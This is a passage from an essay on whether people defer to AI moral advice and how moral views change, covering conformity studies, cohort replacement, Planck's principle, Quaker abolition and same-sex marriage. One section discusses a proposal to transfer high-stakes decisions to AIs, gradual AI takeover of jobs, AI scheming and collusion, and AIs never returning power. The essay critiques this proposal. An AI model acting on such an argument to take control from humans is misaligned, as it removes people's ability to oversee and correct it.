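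Much of the reluctance therefore disappeared once people could read the advice. But the groups answered slightly different questions, and someone can judge that a reply would be useful to the person who asked without adopting its conclusion.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, looked at whether people changed their own answers. Their 165 participants considered 18 dilemmas like the runaway-trolley problem. One group heard the answers of six other people who were secretly working for the researchers, and two groups heard answers from a recorded voice that they believed was an AI. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard went against the ones people usually give. The AI had much less influence than the six people when it gave only a verdict, but about as much when it added a sentence or two of justification.

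People who went along with the human majority often did so only in public. In that group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the same person's private written answer, compared with under 3 per cent in either AI group. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI that gave reasons really changed people's minds. It may have, but its argument was very short, just a sentence mentioning harm minimisation or the principle of double effect. One participant supposed that the AI had all the moral norms uploaded into it. Another thought it knew more about morality than they did, but still felt that the decision had been entirely their own. Some of these people may have been deferring to the AI without noticing.

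People seldom describe themselves as deferring. In the military study *Robots in the moral loop*, nobody who received the robot's advice reported following it blindly. Those who complied gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Liu and Moore found in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* that people's willingness to act on an AI's verdict depended on how well it fitted their existing beliefs and how positive they felt about AI in general.

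Some users do defer to an AI's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes people who repeatedly asked whether their spending, dating or gaming was all right, some in conversations of more than 200 exchanges. These users replied with phrases like "you're right" and often adopted the AI's standards without any moral reasoning of their own.

They come closest in this evidence to Moorhouse and MacAskill's exception, though they were asking about daily life and hadn't decided in advance to follow a wiser self. People probably defer quite often on small questions, or when a verdict is close to what they already think. Deferring to a conclusion as strange as galaxy Joe's would be much harder, because it doesn't fit what the listener believes and comes with no reasons he can use.

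### Moving the decisions elsewhere

Bentham's Bulldog expects people to refuse to defer to AI, and treats this as a reason to let AI make the decisions. If AIs found strange answers to the great moral questions, people might not believe them, and most of those who did wouldn't care. People who conclude that they shouldn't eat meat, or should give away most of their money, rarely act on it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people would shrug if a superintelligent AI announced that the suffering of wild animals was a huge problem. People also tend to make the moral changes they mind least first, so the mistakes left for AI to correct will be the ones they are most attached to.

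Getting such questions wrong could do great harm. Suppose one future contains a trillion people whose lives are each worth 1 unit of welfare, and another contains 10 billion people whose lives are each worth 50. Under totalism, the view that we should add up all the welfare, the first future is twice as good as the second. Under a critical-level theory, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare is above some threshold, and it subtracts value if its welfare is below. If the threshold is 5, the first future is far worse than an empty universe. Philosophers who have spent their careers on this question still disagree.

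Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants most high-stakes decisions to pass to AIs that think carefully about moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. If there turn out to be no moral facts, the AIs should look for a compromise. For example, if half of humanity would become totalists after reflection, totalists would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. The handover should wait until there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, philosophers have judged them better than the best humans, and they have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company.

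People who ignore an AI's moral advice seem unlikely to give it power. Bentham's Bulldog replies that rival groups might each agree to give AIs power because they expect the AIs to take their side, and that a chief executive may hand over to a more capable successor without sharing all of the successor's values. People can accept a procedure before they know its results, as the two scientists did with the mass of the electron, but the scientists had no reason to expect an answer they would hate. The main argument for giving AIs power is that doing so will produce decisions most people would reject.

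Power could also shift to AIs without any general agreement, if they took over one job after another because they did each better. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even a gradual transfer would involve some deliberate choices, such as giving AIs control of the legal system, and that people could insist on the safeguards then. But by then people might find it hard to refuse.

### Who should decide

Handing over these decisions would take them away from the people who now have some say in them. Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters already leave most decisions to representatives, but voters can remove representatives. A better reply is that nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could exclude far more minds than there are humans. Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a deal in which humans keep the solar system and the AIs decide what to do with the rest of space.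 This would protect most of what people care about in practice, although Bentham's Bulldog concedes that they might be horrified by what happened further away.

*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes other scholars' view that AI advisers should only help people question their assumptions and reason for themselves, not act as moral authorities. People would then keep the understanding that Hills values. Bentham's Bulldog welcomes this as a temporary arrangement but doubts it would be enough, because past societies would probably still have committed some of their worst wrongs even with wise AI advisers.

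Even an adviser who knows the answer may have no right to impose it. McGrath distinguishes the authority of a physicist, who knows more than we do, from that of a legislature, which is entitled to decide. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democracy is valuable only for its results, and notes that nobody thinks the public must vote on which cancer treatments to develop. But patients still decide whether to have the treatment, and the claim that only results matter in politics is itself a disputed moral claim, of the kind the AIs were supposed to settle after they had power.

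The AIs might also be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over their decisions to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison assumes we know who the better player is. Carlsen has won thousands of games that anyone can look up, but evidence that an AI was better at ethics would have to come from something like the ladder or Shulman's plan. To reduce the danger, governments could require AIs from several companies to agree before acting, and outside investigators could check that the AIs weren't colluding.

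If humans keep control, they can still hand it over later, but AIs given control might never hand it back. Bentham's Bulldog answers that humans have locked in harmful institutions too, but agrees that an early handover should be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. That would give people a slow veto, which they would be most tempted to use when the AIs did something that appalled them. But they couldn't tell whether the AIs had made a terrible mistake or corrected a human one.

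## Leaving the argument to later generations

A speaker who can't explain a conclusion to people now alive, or get them to take it on trust, may still hope that those people's grandchildren will accept it. Slavery and duelling both lost the support they once had, perhaps because good arguments gradually persuaded people. But a society's opinion can also change through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with different views take their place, without anyone being persuaded. How much these cases should encourage the speaker depends on which process caused the change.

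### Splitting a change in two

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults in 1990, and 300 of them think parents should never hit their children. By 2010, 500 adults think so. Meanwhile, 200 of the original adults have died, 200 young people have grown up, and nobody has moved in or out.

| Group | People | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in both years | 800 | 280 | 360 |
| Died before 2010 | 200 | 20 | |
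| Grew up after 1990 | 200 | | 140 |
| Adults in the town | 1,000 in each year | 300 | 500 |

Support rose by 20 percentage points. People who were adults in both years accounted for 80 of the extra supporters, or 8 points. Cohort replacement accounted for the other 12 points, because the new adults included 140 supporters and the people they replaced had included 20. So 40 per cent of the rise came from people changing their minds and 60 per cent from replacement.

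Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, split replacement further into arrivals and departures, comparing each group with the starting average, which in this town is 30 per cent. The newcomers were 40 points above it and made up a fifth of the town, so their arrival added 8 points. The dead were 20 points below it, so their departure added 4. Sobchuk and Beheim applied this method to the topics of more than 23,000 works of fiction in English from 1850 to 1940. Turnover among authors mattered more than authors changing their topics, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. However, an author who kept writing about the same topics had not necessarily resisted persuasion.

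The 8-point change within people's lives is a net figure. Per 1,000 people, it could represent 80 converts, or 200 converts and 120 people who went the other way. Most opinion surveys can't distinguish these cases because each round samples different people. Researchers usually compare one sample of people born in, say, the 1950s with a later sample of people born in the same years.

Another difficulty is that people's answers may depend on their age, on current events and on what they experienced when they were young. Vaisey (2023) points out in *Cohorts and Cultural Change* that researchers have only two independent facts with which to estimate these three effects, since the survey year and a person's birth year determine their age. If sixty-year-olds in a 2010 survey are more devout than thirty-year-olds, people may become more devout as they age, or people born around 1950 may have been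 more devout all along. More surveys help, but fully separating the three effects always requires a further assumption.

### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. In an earlier version, which Diamond (1980) quotes in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, he said "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul". If this is true of physicists, who largely agree about what counts as evidence, someone arguing for a strange moral conclusion has little reason to expect more success.

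Planck's own experience is a poor example of an argument that had to wait for a new generation. He was complaining about the reception of his early work on the second law of thermodynamics, but by his own account physicists accepted it after little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped to persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

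David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by studying when British scientists came to accept evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among the large majority who accepted it by 1869, age made no difference to how soon they did so. Ten years is too short for deaths to explain much of the change. Most of these scientists had learned a different view when they were young and had given it up. They accepted that species evolve, but many biologists continued to doubt natural selection, Darwin's explanation for it, until well into the twentieth century.

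Diamond later looked at cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. Older economic historians were slower to accept it, but year of birth explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance.

In geology, older scientists were the first to accept that the continents move. In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), the sociologist Peter Messeri studied when 96 North American earth scientists accepted the idea. Those who had done so by 1963, when most geologists still thought it absurd, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists overtook them only after strong evidence appeared in 1966 and 1967. Sobchuk and Beheim suggest that older scientists had more secure jobs and so risked less by holding an unorthodox opinion. A speaker with an unpopular conclusion might therefore do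 well to start with people near the end of their careers.

All these studies concern theories that were eventually accepted. If a generation of professors had suppressed a good idea so thoroughly that nobody revived it, the studies would not include it.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found better evidence for Planck's claim by looking at ordinary research instead of great revolutions. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61, and compared their specialities with similar ones whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years the rise had made up for the fall. Most of the new authors came from other specialities and brought ideas from them.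 The increase was largest among the papers later cited most, at about 38 per cent for the top 1 per cent.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists while those scientists were alive, not because the scientists controlled grants or journals. Thurston similarly discouraged others from studying foliations. In such cases, nobody has been willing to make a good argument, so opponents haven't had the chance to reject it.

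However, Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants, which are weak evidence of whether anybody changed their mind. The outsiders also published correspondingly less in their old specialities, so the deaths didn't increase the total amount of research. Planck was right that a death can open a field to new ideas, but the evidence from Darwin's contemporaries and the geologists counts against his claim that scientists rarely change their minds.

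### How often adults change their minds for good

Scientists have professional reasons to follow the evidence, but most people have no such reasons to keep revising their moral or political views. Sociologists contrast two accounts of how people form these views. In one, people actively update them in response to what they see and hear. In the other, people acquire settled dispositions when young, and a population's views change mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

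Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared these accounts using 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The same people answered the questions three times, about two years apart.

Asking people the same question three times reveals much more than asking twice, because the third answer helps distinguish a change of mind from variation in their answers. Suppose a woman says no the first time and yes the second. If she has changed her mind, her second answer is the better guide to her third. But if she has a settled disposition and her answers vary around it, perhaps because she was tired or understood the question differently, her first answer is as good a guide as her second. In that case, people who went from no to yes should be no more likely to say yes the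 third time than people who went from yes to no.

For most questions, the results better fitted the idea that people have settled dispositions, and most changes didn't last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on questions about public behaviour and prominent issues. Few experiments on moral arguments follow participants for more than a few weeks, so researchers may easily mistake a temporary change for a permanent one.

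Three interviews over about four years could miss a slow conversion. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used six studies that followed people for much longer and found that adults do change permanently as they move through life, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Some of these changes may follow from events rather than arguments. A man who takes his mother in after her stroke may change his mind about what families owe their parents without anyone having argued with him.

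If adults seldom permanently change their minds, it makes sense to address an argument to the young. Generational replacement can then be a slow form of persuasion, in which sixteen-year-olds weigh reasons that their parents dismissed. Or they may just absorb the new view, as their parents absorbed the old one. Survey figures on replacement don't show which of these happened, but historical cases sometimes do.

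### Eighty-eight years among the Quakers

In 1688 four men in Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a short protest to their fellow Quakers against keeping slaves. They appealed to the rule that we should treat others as we want to be treated, whatever their descent or colour. They reminded readers how much Europeans at sea feared being captured and sold by Turks, and asked how Christians who bought Africans were any better. Quakers refused to fight, so the four men also asked what their neighbours would do if the slaves rebelled.

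The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed the protest to a regional meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting, the highest Quaker authority in the area. The yearly meeting declined to judge it, and the protest lay forgotten among Quaker papers until 1844.

This argument had almost none of the difficulties that a speaker from the far future would face. Its recipients already accepted the Golden Rule, rejected violence and believed that God could speak to anyone. They had every concept they needed to understand the protest, and they could read all of it in five minutes. Yet 88 years passed before Philadelphia's yearly meeting told its local meetings, in 1776, to expel members who kept slaves. By then, practically everyone who had been an adult in 1688 was dead.

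Other Quakers kept raising the argument. In 1696 the yearly meeting advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves. In 1738 Benjamin Lay stood up at the meeting and ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, which splashed the people near him. The Quakers disowned him. John Woolman, a tailor and shopkeeper, argued more gently. As a young clerk he had written a bill of sale for an enslaved woman on his employer's orders, and it had troubled him ever since. He published an essay against slaveholding in 1754. In 1758 the yearly meeting barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and sent Woolman and a few others to visit slaveholders at home.

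These visits are probably the best example of persuasion in the story. Woolman sat with people who shared his religion and asked them to apply it, and some of them freed their slaves. Others still refused after repeated visits. The threat of expulsion in 1776 was aimed at them, and a man could give in to it without agreeing with Woolman.

The replacement of older leaders also mattered. In *Quakers and Slavery* (1985), the historian Jean Soderlund found that about 70 per cent of the yearly meeting's leaders owned slaves between 1681 and 1705, and about 10 per cent did by 1756. Few of the earlier leaders were still alive by then, so most of the decline can't have come from them changing their minds. The new leaders had less to lose from reform, which then came quickly.

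Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute the difficulty of persuasion partly to the listener's limited time and ability. The Quakers had plenty of both, and were slow to change mainly because they didn't want to give up valuable property. An argument for a large sacrifice can take three generations to persuade people even when a child could follow it, and a longer or stranger argument is unlikely to be quicker.

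### Same-sex marriage

American opinion about same-sex marriage changed much faster. In the General Social Survey, about 12 per cent of Americans agreed in 1988 that same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and 68 per cent agreed in 2018.

Generational replacement can't explain all of the rise in support. About half of American adults in 2018 were not yet adults in 1988. Even if all of these newcomers had supported same-sex marriage and nobody older had changed their mind, total support in 2018 would have been under 60 per cent, and in reality many of the newcomers were opposed. The sociologist Dawn Baunach, in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage* (2011), attributed about two-thirds of the rise between 1988 and 2006 to change within cohorts and one-third to replacement.

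Generational replacement doesn't guarantee that attitudes will change. In the survey, about seven in ten Americans said in 1973 that sex between people of the same sex was always wrong, and slightly more said so in 1991, although many of the older respondents had died in between. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Relationships*, treat those years as a separate period that ended before attitudes began to change rapidly.

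Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, report that a large part of the change in public opinion generally comes from younger generations replacing older ones, with gay rights as an apparent exception. They find that replacement matters more for subjects that people find hard to discuss. This is what one would expect if conversation changes minds, because people who never talk about a subject won't hear what is wrong with their opinions of it. Once millions of gay people had told their families that they were gay, many Americans could no longer avoid the subject.

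In the Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013), 28 per cent of supporters of same-sex marriage said they had changed their minds on the issue. About a third of those said it was because they knew someone who was gay. A quarter said they had thought about it more or had become more accepting with age. Fewer than one in ten mentioned equal rights, which had been central to the public argument. People aren't always right about why they changed their minds, but these answers suggest that knowing someone gay changed more minds than formal argument did.

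Acquaintance can still count as persuasion. Imagine a father who believes that gay people can't form lasting relationships, and whose daughter then lives happily with another woman for ten years. He has learned that he was wrong about a fact, and he could explain how this affected his opinion of marriage. Getting to know gay couples is also unlikely to turn supporters into opponents, which suggests that the method wouldn't have worked for just any conclusion. But if he changed his view only to stay on good terms with his daughter, he might have made the same concession if she had joined a cult.

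Most heterosexual people also gave up very little when they accepted same-sex marriage, whereas a Quaker who freed his slaves gave up much of his wealth. This may explain more of the difference in speed than the quality of either argument does.

### What drives moral change

Philosophers who think arguments can move people can point to cases where a conclusion clearly did. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, and knew little about the subject until he read up on it. He won. On the ride to London, he got off his horse and sat down by the road, thinking that if the essay was true, somebody should put an end to the slave trade, and he spent much of his life trying to do so.

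Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), suggests why argument might lead people further than they intended. Someone who wants more than their share of the food has to give the rest of the group a reason that could apply to others too, since "because it's me" won't satisfy anybody. Once people are used to giving such reasons, they may find it hard to explain why the reasons should apply only to their own village or their own species.

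In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Michael Huemer makes the stronger claim that there are moral truths and that people have gradually been discovering them. He thinks this best explains why so many societies have changed in the same direction over the centuries, turning against slavery, torture, conquest and the subordination of women. Most people needn't do the reasoning, since a few who think unusually clearly (Clarkson would be a good example) can influence everyone else.

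Kwame Anthony Appiah doubts that argument is enough. In *The Honor Code* (2010), he observes that people knew the main arguments against duelling in Britain, foot-binding in China and the Atlantic slave trade long before they gave up these practices. He thinks they gave them up because the connection with honour changed. Chinese families had bound their daughters' feet for centuries, partly to make them respectable wives. In the late nineteenth century, educated Chinese began to see that foreigners despised the country for it. Families joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise removed a parent's best reason for continuing the custom, which in many places collapsed within a generation.

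Honour explains the timing of the change well, but it gives a listener little reason to think the new view is right, since honour supported foot-binding before it helped to end the practice. Making a practice shameful may work equally well against a good one.

In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), Elizabeth Anderson explains why powerful people so often resist good arguments. Power lets them ignore the people they harm, and their interests bias their reasoning. Argument alone rarely corrects this, so those at the bottom have to make themselves heard through petitions, boycotts, strikes and sometimes revolt. Anderson also takes from Mill the idea of an experiment in living, which tests a moral view by seeing what happens when people live by it. Defenders of slavery in the British Caribbean had predicted that freed people would massacre their former owners,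 but this did not happen after emancipation in the 1830s. After Massachusetts began to allow same-sex marriages in 2004, other Americans could see whether their own marriages suffered.

However, people may disagree about what an experiment shows. Jamaica produced less sugar after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to grow food on their own land. Planters called this a failure, but families who had their own farms for the first time had no reason to agree.

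In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans evolved to be flexible about whom they care for. People tend to develop a narrow morality and treat strangers as threats when they face violence from other groups, infectious disease or severe scarcity, but they can extend their concern more widely when life is safe and prosperous. If this is right, someone who wants a moral argument to succeed may achieve more by building hospitals than by improving the argument. Moral progress can also reverse when danger returns or when a politician convinces people that it has.

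These accounts explain different parts of a change. Prosperity can make people more willing to care about strangers, but they still have to recognize that slavery is wrong. Someone like Clarkson or Woolman has to reach that conclusion first, and argument seems to matter most at that stage. Winning over a majority has usually taken more than argument, especially when the majority was profiting from the wrong. Argument came closest to being enough among the Quakers, but even they needed new leaders and a threat of expulsion.

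### Better, or only later

All of this assumes that the later view was an improvement. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that we would probably think so whatever had happened. The history that produced modern values also shaped us, so past changes in values look to us like progress. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might be just as confident that moral progress had led to their own values.

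Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three other explanations of the trend that Huemer describes. The trend may have been a single wave of liberal values that could easily have gone another way. Industrial societies may favour liberal values because those values help economies grow, in which case the trend could end once human labour loses its economic value. Or countries that trade with one another may have found it convenient to hold similar views. None of these explanations requires anyone to have discovered a moral truth, and none gives us reason to expect the trend to continue.

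They add that people tend to notice only the improvements. Someone who wants to maximize total happiness might regret the fall in family size over the past two centuries. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

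One reply is that we can judge some changes without relying on modern values, because the old view depended on false claims. Slaveholders said their slaves were content but advertised rewards for those who ran away. Opponents of women's suffrage predicted harms that did not follow. People who gave up these views because the claims were false had found a mistake by their own standards, which is the kind of gain Taylor looks for.

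Anderson's work suggests another reply, based on how people reached their opinions. A man who decides whether slavery is acceptable without hearing from any slave is likely to be wrong, like a judge who hears only one side. If people change their minds after finally hearing the other side, that is some reason to trust the new view, whatever it is. Even a slaveholder would have expected a court to hear both sides in a dispute over his own land, which weakens the objection that wanting to hear everyone is itself a modern value.

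These replies defend particular changes well, such as the end of slavery, but they don't justify general confidence that later generations know better. If people in 300 years prefer galaxy Joe's mirrors to happy puppies, we would need to know how they came to that view before treating it as evidence that the mirrors are better.

### When nobody can speak for themselves

Slaves, women and gay people could all tell others what was being done to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many of the most important moral questions ahead concern beings who can't. Chickens don't organise, and people who will exist only if we make certain choices can't complain if we choose differently. Engineers may also design digital minds that never object to serving us and really enjoy it, even if such servitude is bad.

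Several causes of past progress would then be missing. The victims would not strike, and none would run away and so disprove the claim that they are content. Anderson's reason for trusting a change of view would not apply to people who don't yet exist, since nobody can hear their side. With the digital servants it could even mislead us, because they would sincerely say they were happy if we asked them. The only remaining argument would be philosophical, about whether that settles the matter.

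People have sometimes acted for those who could not act for themselves. Chinese families' promises to stop binding girls' feet worked, although the young girls themselves did not lead the movement. In 1822 the British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle. But families gave up little by ending foot-binding once their neighbours had stopped too, and the 1822 law still let farmers raise and kill animals for food. When concern for animals conflicted with cheap meat in the twentieth century, people mostly chose cheap meat.

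Generational replacement doesn't particularly help here, because young people usually start from the practices they grow up with. Children whose families had contented digital servants might find the objection to having such servants even stranger than their grandparents did. A few people with nothing to gain from the argument might need to preserve it for a long time. Someone would also have to keep teaching it, since the Germantown protest persuaded nobody while it lay among the Quakers' papers.

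Waiting can also do harm. If the argument about chickens took 88 years, as the argument about slavery did among the Quakers, and people went on killing 200 million chickens a day, about 6.4 trillion would die before it was settled. People may also be unable to delay a few decisions that long. If one generation irreversibly settles how humanity will use the rest of the galaxy, its grandchildren may be persuaded of the right answer too late to act on it.
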